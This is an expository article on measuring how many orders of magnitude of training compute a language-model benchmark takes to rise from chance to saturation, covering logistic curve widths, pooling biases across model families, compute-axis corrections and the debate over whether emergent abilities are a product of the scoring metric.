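# How many orders of magnitude of training compute a language model benchmark takes to go from chance to saturation

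## What the width of a benchmark curve measures

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from a very large sample of it. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare these models. On a hard benchmark, models trained with little computation usually do no better than guessing. Models trained with more begin to score above chance, and the strongest come close to the maximum score. Scores plotted against the logarithm of training computation often form an S-shaped curve, which starts flat, rises, and then flattens again.

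The width of a benchmark's S-shaped curve is the increase in training compute between its lower and upper bends, counted in factors of ten. A width of one means that a tenfold increase takes models from just above chance to nearly perfect scores, while a width of four means that this takes a ten-thousandfold increase. A forecaster who knows the width and where today's models are on the curve can estimate how much more compute models should need to reach nearly perfect scores.

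### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as the addition or multiplication of two numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network, and for a dense transformer (one in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text) a short formula gives a good estimate:

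C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) derive the 6 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, and this backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward one, or 4N. The total is 6N operations per token. The estimate leaves out the table that turns tokens into numbers. It also leaves out some computation that grows with the length of text the model reads at once, which is small when the model is large and the text fairly short.

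*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) lists parameter and token counts for several well-known models. Multiplying the two counts together and then by 6 gives an estimate of training compute in FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, used about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP by this estimate. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, used about 5.9 × 10²³. For Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the estimate is 5.0 × 10²³, about 12% below the paper's figure of 5.76 × 10²³.

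An error of that size hardly matters on the scale of a benchmark curve. A model's position on the horizontal axis is z = log₁₀ C, so one unit is an order of magnitude (OOM), or a factor of ten. The discrepancy for Gopher is 0.06 OOM. The largest training run known to the research institute Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That puts Grok 4 at z = 26.7, which is 3.2 OOM above GPT-3 at z = 23.5.

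### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is a simpler measure than a benchmark score. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The loss is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Some researchers quote perplexity, the exponential of the loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats the two as equivalent measures of progress.

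Loss falls with compute in a very regular way. Kaplan and colleagues found that, with model size and data chosen well for each budget, loss is proportional to C raised to the power −0.050. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Researchers call regularities of this kind scaling laws. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, gives the plainest description of the pattern: a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The line cannot stay straight forever, because even an ideal predictor could not guess every next word. Hoffmann and colleagues accordingly write the loss as

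L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where E is the part that no amount of training removes, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow.

Loss describes only the first stage of training. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 paper and now chief science officer of Anthropic, points out that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). This later training affects benchmark scores, so two models with the same loss can score quite differently.

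### Two kinds of test, and two benchmarks

On a multiple-choice benchmark with four options, random guessing scores about 25%, so the useful part of the scale starts there. On a free-answer benchmark, the model has to produce the answer itself, perhaps a number or a rearranged word, so guessing scores almost nothing and the scale starts near zero. However, free answers can be hard to grade. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) chose multiple choice for that reason in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, noting that free generation had no standard metric.

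MMLU, the benchmark by Hendrycks and colleagues, covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Students gathered its 15,908 four-option questions from freely available sources such as practice exams. In the original set-up, the model sees up to five solved examples before each question, and its answer is whichever of the letters A to D it rates most probable. Versions of GPT-3 with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The 175-billion-parameter version scored 43.9%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 89.8%.

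BIG-Bench, the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark, is a collection of over 200 language tasks. Researchers often use a subset of 23 called BIG-Bench Hard. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) reports that this subset excludes every task on which the best reported model already beat the average human rater, along with tasks that had too few examples, too many subtasks, no human scores for comparison or an unsuitable metric. The remaining tasks include working out dates and evaluating logical expressions. Their chance scores differ because the number of possible answers varies. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) counts eight tasks with only two possible answers and another five with at most five.

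### The logistic curve and its width

A benchmark score has a lowest and a highest value, so it cannot follow a power law for long, and researchers usually model it in two steps. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the traditional method as fitting loss to compute and then fitting the benchmark score to loss with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function. Other researchers model accuracy directly from compute. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) does this and reports that benchmark accuracy is predictable this way too.

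The most common sigmoid is the logistic curve. With z = log₁₀ C, it reads

accuracy = floor + (ceiling − floor) × σ(β(z − z₀)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The floor is the score a model gets without the ability the benchmark tests, usually the chance score. The ceiling is the highest attainable score, which is below 100% if some answer keys are wrong. The midpoint z₀ is the log compute at which the curve is halfway between floor and ceiling, and the steepness β sets how quickly the curve rises.

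Subtracting the floor and dividing by the distance from floor to ceiling gives the normalised score s, which runs from 0 at chance to 1 at the ceiling. In terms of s the curve becomes a straight line:

ln(s/(1 − s)) = β(z − z₀)

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses a relation of this form to link benchmark results to log compute, with a normalised error rate in place of the score.

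The transition width follows in two lines. At s = 0.1 the left-hand side is ln(1/9), or −2.197. At s = 0.9 it is ln 9, or +2.197. The distance between those two points along the compute axis is therefore

W = 2 ln 9 / β = 4.39/β

This 10%-to-90% distance is the transition width. Some analysts may prefer 5% to 95%, which replaces 9 with 19 and gives a width of 2 ln 19/β = 5.89/β. For any given curve, this is 34% larger than the 10%-to-90% width, so two published widths are comparable only if they use the same limits.

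The width also follows from the slope. The slope of s with respect to z is βs(1 − s), which is greatest at the midpoint, where s(1 − s) = 1/4. The greatest slope is thus β/4 per order of magnitude, and substituting it into the formula for W gives

W = 1.10 / greatest slope

A hypothetical four-option test has a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 95%, a midpoint at 10²³ FLOP and β = 1.10. Its width is 4.39/1.10, or 4.0 OOM.

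| Training compute (FLOP) | Normalised score | Accuracy | Normalised points gained over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 4% | 27% | |
| 10²¹ | 10% | 32% | 6 |
| 10²² | 25% | 42% | 15 |
| 10²³ | 50% | 60% | 25 |
| 10²⁴ | 75% | 78% | 25 |
| 10²⁵ | 90% | 88% | 15 |
| 10²⁶ | 96% | 93% | 6 |

The tenfold increase in compute that raises the score most is centred on the midpoint, from 10²²·⁵ to 10²³·⁵ FLOP, and adds about 27 normalised points. That is 19 points of raw accuracy, because the floor and ceiling are 70 points apart. Anyone who reads a slope off a published graph of raw accuracy has to divide it by the distance from floor to ceiling before using the formula.

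When a curve is steep, using the gain over a tenfold increase in compute as the midpoint slope overstates the width. If β is 4.39, the width is 1 OOM and the slope at the midpoint is 110 normalised points per OOM, but the gain over the central tenfold increase is 80 points because the curve flattens on either side of the midpoint. Putting 80 into the slope formula would give a width of 1.37 OOM. The same mistake in the example above changes the answer by less than 3%.

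Many fitting programs use natural logarithms, and a slope per unit of ln C must be multiplied by 2.30 to give β per order of magnitude. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-curve with an asymptote, an exponent and a midpoint. Multiplying that exponent by 2.30 also gives β, though the fit uses compute from the reinforcement learning stage.

Scaling theory does not imply that the curve is exactly logistic. Under the 2020 power law, four successive tenfold increases in compute reduce a loss of 1.00 to 0.89, 0.79, 0.71 and 0.63, so the fourth lowers the loss by only about 70% as much as the first. If scores plotted against loss formed a symmetric S, the same scores plotted against log compute would form an S somewhat stretched at the upper end. This distortion is slight for a curve that spans one or two orders of magnitude but could matter for one that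 spans five or six.

### Midpoint, width and predictability

Discussions of how "suddenly" models acquire an ability tend to conflate where the curve rises, how fast it rises, and how early anyone could have predicted the rise.

The midpoint measures where on the compute axis the curve rises. A harder benchmark may have the same width as an easier one but a midpoint at a hundred times the compute. A better training recipe can also move the midpoint. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, and it scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven points above Gopher, because training a smaller model on more text used the compute more efficiently.

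The width measures how fast the curve rises with training compute, so a benchmark can have a wide curve and still go from chance to near-perfect in a year or two. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 OOM a year. At that pace, a 4-OOM transition would take 5.7 years, but training recipes also improve in the meantime, and at an uneven rate. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster per year since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Steady fivefold growth in compute would not produce such a break under a fixed power law. New models also don't necessarily need record amounts of compute. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including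 some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

How predictable a benchmark is depends partly on the width of its curve. Suppose that noise hides any normalised score below 5%. The logistic curve passes 5% at a distance of 2.94/β before the midpoint, which is two-thirds of the transition width. A curve 4 OOM wide therefore gives 2.7 OOM of warning before the midpoint, while one that is 1 OOM wide gives 0.67. The scores of the three smaller GPT-3 models on MMLU gave no warning, because a line through them would have put the largest model at chance as well. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) likewise found, in tests on 36 models, that S-curves fitted to weaker models predicted overall benchmark scores one OOM further on with an average error of 6 percentage points,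 but only once some progress was visible.

How predictable a benchmark's rise is also depends on the forecaster's data. Ruan and colleagues note that with only five models across many orders of magnitude, a smooth but steep sigmoid can look like a jump. They took four BIG-Bench tasks that earlier work had labelled "emergent", meaning that small models lacked the ability and large ones had it, and forecast the scores of strong models from weak ones. Forecasts from training compute alone did poorly, while forecasts from the models' results on other benchmarks did much better. Since the scores to be forecast were the same in both cases, failing to predict a rise is weak evidence that the rise spans a narrow range of compute.

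### Where saturation begins

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the ceiling that it no longer separates them. The logistic curve approaches its ceiling but never reaches it, so the compute needed for saturation depends on the cutoff chosen. In the invented example, with its midpoint at 10²³ FLOP, the normalised score reaches 90% at 10²⁵ FLOP, 95% at about 5 × 10²⁵ and 99% at about 1.5 × 10²⁷. Going from 90% to 99% takes more than two orders of magnitude of compute, over half the transition width.

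Researchers do not agree on a cutoff for saturation, and they usually state it in raw accuracy. Kazemi and colleagues called BIG-Bench Hard saturated when leading models passed 90%. Epoch AI took 80% as human level on BIG-Bench. The same raw accuracy can fall at different points on the curve, depending on the benchmark's ceiling. On a four-option test, a raw accuracy of 90% is a normalised score of 87% if the ceiling is 100%, but 93% if errors in the answer key lower the ceiling to 95%. With β = 1.10, those scores lie 1.7 and 2.3 OOM above the midpoint.

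## Choosing the models and the compute axis

Drawing a benchmark curve requires scores from models at several levels of training compute. A single model family, in which one developer trains models of different sizes with the same recipe, gives the cleanest comparison because little besides compute changes from one model to the next. But families are small. Ruan and colleagues say an open family usually has three to five sizes, and even EleutherAI's Pythia, which was built for research, has only eight.

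The sizes also tend to lie close together on the compute axis. Meta trained the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens each, so the family spans 1 OOM, from 8.4 × 10²² to 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. If a benchmark's transition is 4 OOM wide, these three models cover a quarter of it, and many different S-curves will pass close to all three scores.

The alternative is a pooled fit, which puts one curve through models from several families. Epoch AI's 2023 study pooled 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, covering five orders of magnitude. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) pooled 809 models. Such a fit has plenty of points over a wide range, but the models were trained with different recipes, and the recipe strongly affects compute efficiency. Among models from ten major developers, Mertens and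 colleagues found a 41-fold gap in compute efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles, even after allowing for developer and release date. That gap is 1.6 OOM on the compute axis, enough to distort a curve only two or three OOM wide.

### How pooling flattens or steepens a curve

Suppose two model families each have a transition width of 2 OOM, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer, s/(1 − s), by nine. Family A reaches a normalised score of 50% at 10²⁴ FLOP. Family B has a better recipe and reaches 50% at 10²² FLOP.

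| Training compute (FLOP) | Family A | Family B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 0.1% | 10% | 5% |
| 10²² | 1% | 50% | 26% |
| 10²³ | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| 10²⁴ | 50% | 99% | 74% |
| 10²⁵ | 90% | 99.9% | 95% |

The average takes 3.3 OOM to climb from 10% to 90%, although each family alone takes at most 2. A smaller gap between the two midpoints widens the average less. If they were 1 OOM apart, the average would take 2.4 OOM.

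This flattening comes from averaging the scores themselves. Fitting a straight line to the log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), would recover the correct width here, because both families cover the same range of compute, so the offset between them cancels.

When efficiency and compute rise together, neither method gives the right answer. Imagine three generations of models, each with ten times the compute of the last and a recipe about three times (0.5 OOM) as efficient. The first model has 10²³ FLOP and its family's midpoint is at 10²⁴, so it scores 10%. The second has 10²⁴ FLOP and a midpoint at 10²³·⁵, and scores 75%. The third has 10²⁵ FLOP and a midpoint at 10²³, and scores 99%. A logistic curve passes exactly through all three, with a width of 1.33 OOM. Yet anyone who scaled up one of these recipes would find a width of 2. In general, if efficiency improves by g OOM for each OOM of compute across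 the pool, then

pooled width = family width / (1 + g)

In the example g is 0.5, but it can be negative if the newer, more efficient models are mostly small. If g were −0.5, the pooled width would be 4 OOM, twice the true figure.

Both tendencies appear in the data of Mertens and colleagues, which run from late 2022 to early 2025. Over that period, the training compute of the best-scoring model on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, rose by a factor of nearly 5,000, while the least compute any major developer used to reach a normalised score of 15% fell 50-fold. A pool of record-setting models will therefore tend to make the curve too steep, and a leaderboard full of recent small models will tend to make it too flat.

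Adding release date to the regression helps, but release date and compute are correlated. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) corrected benchmark scores first for release date, then for date and compute together. The second correction removed less of the variation that the benchmarks share than the first did, probably because later models are also larger.

### An estimate of the bias

The size of the steepening can be worked out from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Their model of a benchmark score is

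score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the capability of the language model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues fix both with WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, by setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. They then estimate everything else by least squares from 1,324 scores. Training compute plays no part in this step.

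Compute comes in afterwards, through a straight line:

C = k ln F + b

F is training compute in FLOP, k is the capability gained per unit of ln F, and b is the quality of the training recipe. Ho and colleagues estimated k within single model families to keep b constant. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta and with four models each. The estimates were 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, averaging 0.168. Fitting one line to all models with a compute estimate gave a k of 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.24. They had expected this pooled figure to be too high because it includes gains that came from better recipes.

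Substituting the second equation into the first gives a logistic curve in ln F with slope αk. Per order of magnitude the slope is β = 2.30αk, so the width is

W = 4.39 / (2.30αk) = 1.91 / (αk)

For any one benchmark, α is the same in both cases, so pooling shrinks the implied width by about a quarter, to 0.168/0.22, or 0.76, of the family width. In the earlier formula, g is 0.31, which means a tenfold increase in compute came with a roughly twofold gain in efficiency.

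That quarter is a rough figure. The shrinkage is 9% measured against LLaMA 2 alone and 45% against LLaMA 3.1 alone. Ho and colleagues could not explain LLaMA 3.1's low slope and were inclined to distrust it. However, another of their regressions also suggests that the pooled slope is too high. They fitted capability to log compute and release date together, and found that capability rose by 0.37 a year at fixed compute, which they equate to a 20-fold annual gain in efficiency. This implies k = 0.37/ln 20, or about 0.12. Allowing for date cuts the pooled slope nearly in half, although the correlation between date and compute makes this estimate fragile too.

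### Loss-equivalent compute

Results differ between model families partly because two developers with the same budget may divide it differently between parameters and training text, and the worse division wastes compute. Loss-equivalent compute, which Epoch AI calls scaled compute, is an easy way to remove this difference. The analyst puts a model's parameter count N and token count D into a scaling law to predict its loss, then finds the smallest training budget that would reach the same loss with the best division between N and D. That budget replaces 6ND on the horizontal axis.

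The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, with the constants they fitted, is

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N⁰·³⁴ + 410.7/D⁰·²⁸

Gopher's predicted loss is 1.993. Nearly all of the avoidable part comes from the last term, because the model is very large for the amount of text it was trained on. Under this law, the least compute that can reach 1.993 is 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, using a model of about 16 billion parameters trained on 1.3 trillion tokens. Gopher used about four times that much compute. For Chinchilla, the same calculation gives 4.9 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the 5.9 × 10²³ it used. The two models have almost the same raw compute, but Chinchilla is nearly 0.6 OOM ahead on the new axis, and it also scores higher on MMLU.

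There is evidence that loss is a better axis than compute when the training text stays the same. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training. The three sizes traced different curves on most tasks when their performance was plotted against compute, but followed the same trend when it was plotted against loss, with more scatter among the smaller models.

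The correction does not account for data quality or the rest of the recipe, because the formula assigns the same loss to any two models with the same N and D. Using measured losses would not solve this. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) gives the example of two versions of the open model OpenLLaMA, whose pretraining losses are not comparable because they were trained on different collections of text.

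### A compute scale built from benchmark scores

Ruan and colleagues handle differences in recipe by placing each model according to its results on other benchmarks. They take the scores of 77 base models (models given only pretraining) from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They then use principal component analysis to find a few weighted combinations of the scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first combination, a kind of general ability, explains nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explain about 97%.

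Within each family, these component scores rise in a nearly straight line with log compute:

S = θ log C + ν

Each model family has its own slope θ and offset ν. The line fits the first component well, with R² above 0.9. The relationship between the components and the benchmark under study is the same for all families. Ruan and colleagues combine the three components into one number, P, and fit the benchmark score as a logistic function of P. They can then fit a single curve to every model, including those whose compute is secret, such as GPT-4.

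P has no units, so the last step converts it into compute. Ruan and colleagues choose Llama 2 as the reference family and fit a straight line relating its models' P to their log compute. The inverse of this line gives the compute at which a Llama 2 model would have the same P as any other model. Suppose that for Llama 2, P is 0 at 10²³ FLOP and rises by 2 per OOM. A model from another family with a P of 1 then has a Llama-2-equivalent compute of 10²³·⁵ FLOP, however much compute its developer used.

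A width on this axis is the width for Llama 2, which in the example is 4.39/2, or 2.2 OOM. If P rises by only 1.5 per OOM in some other family, that family needs 2.9 OOM of its own compute for the same transition. Llama 2 also has only three sizes, spread over 1 OOM, so the rest of the axis is extrapolated from them in both directions. If the benchmark under study closely resembles one of the tests used to compute the components, the fit partly predicts a score from itself. For this reason, Ruan and colleagues dropped the mathematics test GSM8K from the components when they studied arithmetic tasks.

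The method can work with few models. Ruan and colleagues chose 12 of their 47 weaker models to make the expected prediction error small, and kept most of the accuracy they got with all 47.

*Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) compromises between separate lines and one common line by assuming that every family gains skill from extra parameters and tokens at the same rate, but from its own starting level. This is practical because a family's starting level can be estimated from one model, while its slope needs at least two. Whether it is safe for estimating widths depends on how much slopes differ. The three Llama families of Ho and colleagues suggest that they may differ by more than half. However, Mertens and colleagues tested whether the slope on MMLU-Pro changed between release periods and found no statistically significant change. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling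 Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) also gives each family its own abilities and leaves family-specific slopes to future work.

### The best models at each level of compute

A researcher can also ignore weak recipes instead of adjusting for them. In the table above, family B scores higher at every level of compute, so a curve along the top of the data would have B's width of 2 OOM. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) fit curves of this kind in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They use about 5,000 existing results, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights, and test another 2,400 models themselves. Their six benchmarks are MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard, the graduate-level science test GPQA, the multi-step reasoning test MUSR, the instruction-following test IFEval, and MATH Level 5, the hardest problems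 in a collection of competition mathematics.

Most of these models are post-trained, which means that someone has trained a base model further, for example to follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues assign each one the pretraining compute of its base model and look for the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute. They avoid the maximum because it rises with the number of models tested and a single odd result can determine it. One model built on Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, while the next best model built on Llama 3.2 1B scored 36%.

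The curve is a logistic with a free floor and ceiling. To make it follow the 98th percentile, Zhang and colleagues replace squared error with a smoothed version of the pinball loss. If u is a model's score minus the height of the curve, the penalty is

(1/κ) ln(1 + e^(κu)) + (τ − 1)u

with τ = 0.98 and κ = 50. For a model well above the curve this comes to about 0.98 times its distance from the curve, and for a model well below it to about 0.02 times the distance. A point above the curve therefore pulls 49 times as hard as a point below it, and the curve settles where roughly 2% of the models lie above.

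The main test divides the leaderboard into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025. It fits curves in one period and checks them in the next. The calibration error is the gap between 98% and the share of models that fall on or below the curve, averaged over benchmarks and periods.

| Type of curve | Error in the same period (percentage points) | Error in the next period (percentage points) |
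|---|---|---|
| Flat line, ignoring compute | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Separate level for each compute range | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Flexible rising curve | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Logistic | 1.8 | 2.2 |

The logistic has the lowest error on later models, but that is limited evidence about its shape. An error of 2.2 points could mean that about 4% of new models beat the curve instead of 2%, and a flat line that doesn't depend on compute is only 1.4 points worse. The number of models is also a poor guide to how well the data determine the width. In the last period, only 17 base models have at least ten descendants. Together they account for 1,115 post-trained models, but those models have only about 17 distinct values on the horizontal axis.

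The curves held fairly steady between periods for four of the benchmarks, but kept rising for MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, IFEval. In a separate fit by Zhang and colleagues, based on model size and date, the 98th-percentile score of a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the start and end of their data, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Results from their newly tested models also show that the MATH Level 5 curve rose mainly at high compute and changed little at low compute. This made the curve steeper, so a width for this benchmark needs a date.

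Post-training explains much of the difference between benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, base models already score close to the curve for post-trained ones, while on MATH Level 5 and IFEval they fall far short of it. Base models' scores also rise much less consistently with compute than the best post-trained scores do, and a larger base model from one family often scores below a smaller one from another. Fitting one curve to both base and post-trained models would therefore do little harm on MMLU-Pro but could badly distort the curve for MATH.

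### What the compute axis now misses

All these methods need an estimate of training compute, if only for a reference family. If every estimate is too low by the same factor, the curve moves sideways and its width stays the same. Random errors make the curve wider. For example, in a straight-line fit to log-odds, if the true values of log compute have a standard deviation of 1 OOM and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 OOM, the slope comes out 20% too low and the width 25% too large. Errors that grow or shrink with model size are the worst.

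Undisclosed compute can produce errors of that sort, since the developers of the largest models publish the least about them. Mertens and colleagues rely on outside estimates for proprietary models, and they place OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. Estimates for open models can also be wrong. The same dataset lists DeepSeek V3 at 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, which is what 6ND gives for all of its 671 billion parameters. But DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion parameters for each token. Counting only those gives 10²⁴·⁵ FLOP, which is 1.3 OOM lower.

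Overstating compute at the top stretches the upper part of a curve. This may be one reason why Mertens and colleagues found that, among major developers, the log-odds on MMLU-Pro rose by 1.10 per tenfold increase in compute for models below the median but by only 0.47 for those above it. With a logistic curve that has the right floor and ceiling, the log-odds would rise at the same rate in both halves.

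Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, has the opposite effect on the compute count. Nvidia made its Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining the smaller model to imitate the original. Mertens and colleagues list it at 10²¹·⁴ FLOP, too little to include the larger model's training, and use it as their example of how little compute a developer now needs to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro. Synthetic data, which is training text written by another model, also leads to an undercount, because 6ND includes the compute used to train on the text but not the compute used to generate it. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate of k but point out that developers often do not say which models are distilled. They also suspect that many recent models trained on synthetic data, but could not tell how much.

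The final training run accounts for only part of a developer's spending on compute. Epoch AI has used the stock-market filings of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, to compare the cost of final runs with total spending on research compute. Experiments that improve the training recipe raise the final model's score, but the axis leaves out the compute they use.

Reinforcement learning after pretraining may now be the largest omission. All the models that advanced the frontier in Ho and colleagues' data after October 2024 were reasoning models, which learn through this kind of training to work through a problem at length before answering. Mertens and colleagues left ten such models out of their analysis because some of their extra ability comes from compute used while answering, which no measure of training compute includes. Zhang and colleagues count only pretraining compute, so on their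 graphs reinforcement learning raises a model's score without moving it along the compute axis. When they plotted leading models, many of them proprietary, scores on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, still rose with compute. Scores on MATH Level 5 and on a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, did not, so those plots can't be used to measure how many orders of magnitude either benchmark takes to go from chance to saturation.

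## Choosing the score: exact match, accuracy or probability

Even with the same models and questions, the choice of score can change where the rise falls on the compute axis and how many orders of magnitude it spans. Exact match gives a point only if the whole answer is right, while partial credit counts how much of the answer is right. An evaluator can also ignore what the model writes and record the probability it gave to the correct answer.

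The scoring rule is central to the dispute over emergent abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) noticed that the loss on correct answers was already improving in small models whose task scores were still close to random. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) offer a general explanation: the error rate per token falls smoothly, and the scoring rule makes this improvement look like a jump.

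### The mirage argument

Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls smoothly within a model family, for example as a power of the parameter count. The probability of the right token, p = e^(−loss), then rises smoothly too. If an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, then

chance of an exact match = pᴸ

expected number of wrong tokens = L(1 − p)

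For a five-token answer, raising the per-token accuracy p from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the expected number of errors from 2.5 to 1 and raises the exact-match score from 3% to 33%. Raising p again, to 0.95, cuts the expected number of errors by only another 0.75, to 0.25, but raises the exact-match score to 77%.

Small tests and wide gaps between model sizes make the jump look sharper. The lowest score above zero on a test of 100 questions is 1%, so a model with a true success rate of 0.1% will usually get zero.

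### Evidence from GPT-3, BIG-Bench and image models

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match scores rose suddenly with model size, the familiar pattern. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one has to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer. On this score the models improved steadily with size. This is the paper's most convincing result, because only the scoring rule differed. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match, and scores fell roughly geometrically as the answers grew longer, as pᴸ predicts.

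They also surveyed published results on BIG-Bench. For each combination of task, metric and model family, they divided the gap between the best and worst results by the typical change from one model size to the next. The resulting value is high when nearly all the improvement happens in one step. By this measure, at most five of 39 metrics showed possible emergence. In a separate list that Wei had annotated by hand, multiple-choice accuracy and exact match accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two metrics, since a common metric will also appear often among the emergent abilities. Some of the sharp improvements may also be due to chance, because so many combinations were possible. The paper counts at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes about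 90,000 combinations (the paper gives the total as a million).

For Google's LaMDA models, the researchers replaced accuracy with the Brier score on the same tasks. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. The jumps disappeared, although *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* later found thresholds on MMLU that remained under the Brier score.

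Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average squared error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images with an error below a fixed cutoff, such as 0.003, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved gradually when scored on single characters, but much more sharply when they had to get three in a row right. These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not how many published jumps arose this way. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

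### How answer length affects the width

A little algebra turns the model into a statement about transition width. Let the loss per token be aC^(−γ), where C is training compute and a and γ are positive constants. The chance of getting all L tokens right is then

P = exp(−L a C^(−γ))

This reaches 10% when L a C^(−γ) equals ln 10, or 2.303, and 90% when it equals −ln 0.9, or 0.105. Between those two points, C^(−γ) has to fall by a factor of 21.9, so the width in orders of magnitude is

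W = log₁₀(21.9)/γ = 1.34/γ

The answer length L has dropped out. It does affect the midpoint, where L a C^(−γ) equals ln 2:

z₀ = (log₁₀ L + log₁₀(a/ln 2))/γ

An answer of L tokens therefore needs log₁₀(L)/γ orders of magnitude (OOM) more compute than a one-token answer to reach 50%. If γ is 0.3, the width is 4.5 OOM for any answer length, and the rise comes 2.3 OOM later for five tokens than for one. In the following example, the one-token curve has its midpoint at 10²¹ FLOP.

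| Training compute (FLOP) | One-token answer | Five-token answer, exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 6% | 0.0001% |
| 10²⁰ | 25% | 0.1% |
| 10²¹ | 50% | 3% |
| 10²² | 71% | 18% |
| 10²³ | 84% | 42% |
| 10²⁴ | 92% | 65% |
| 10²⁵ | 96% | 80% |
| 10²⁶ | 98% | 90% |

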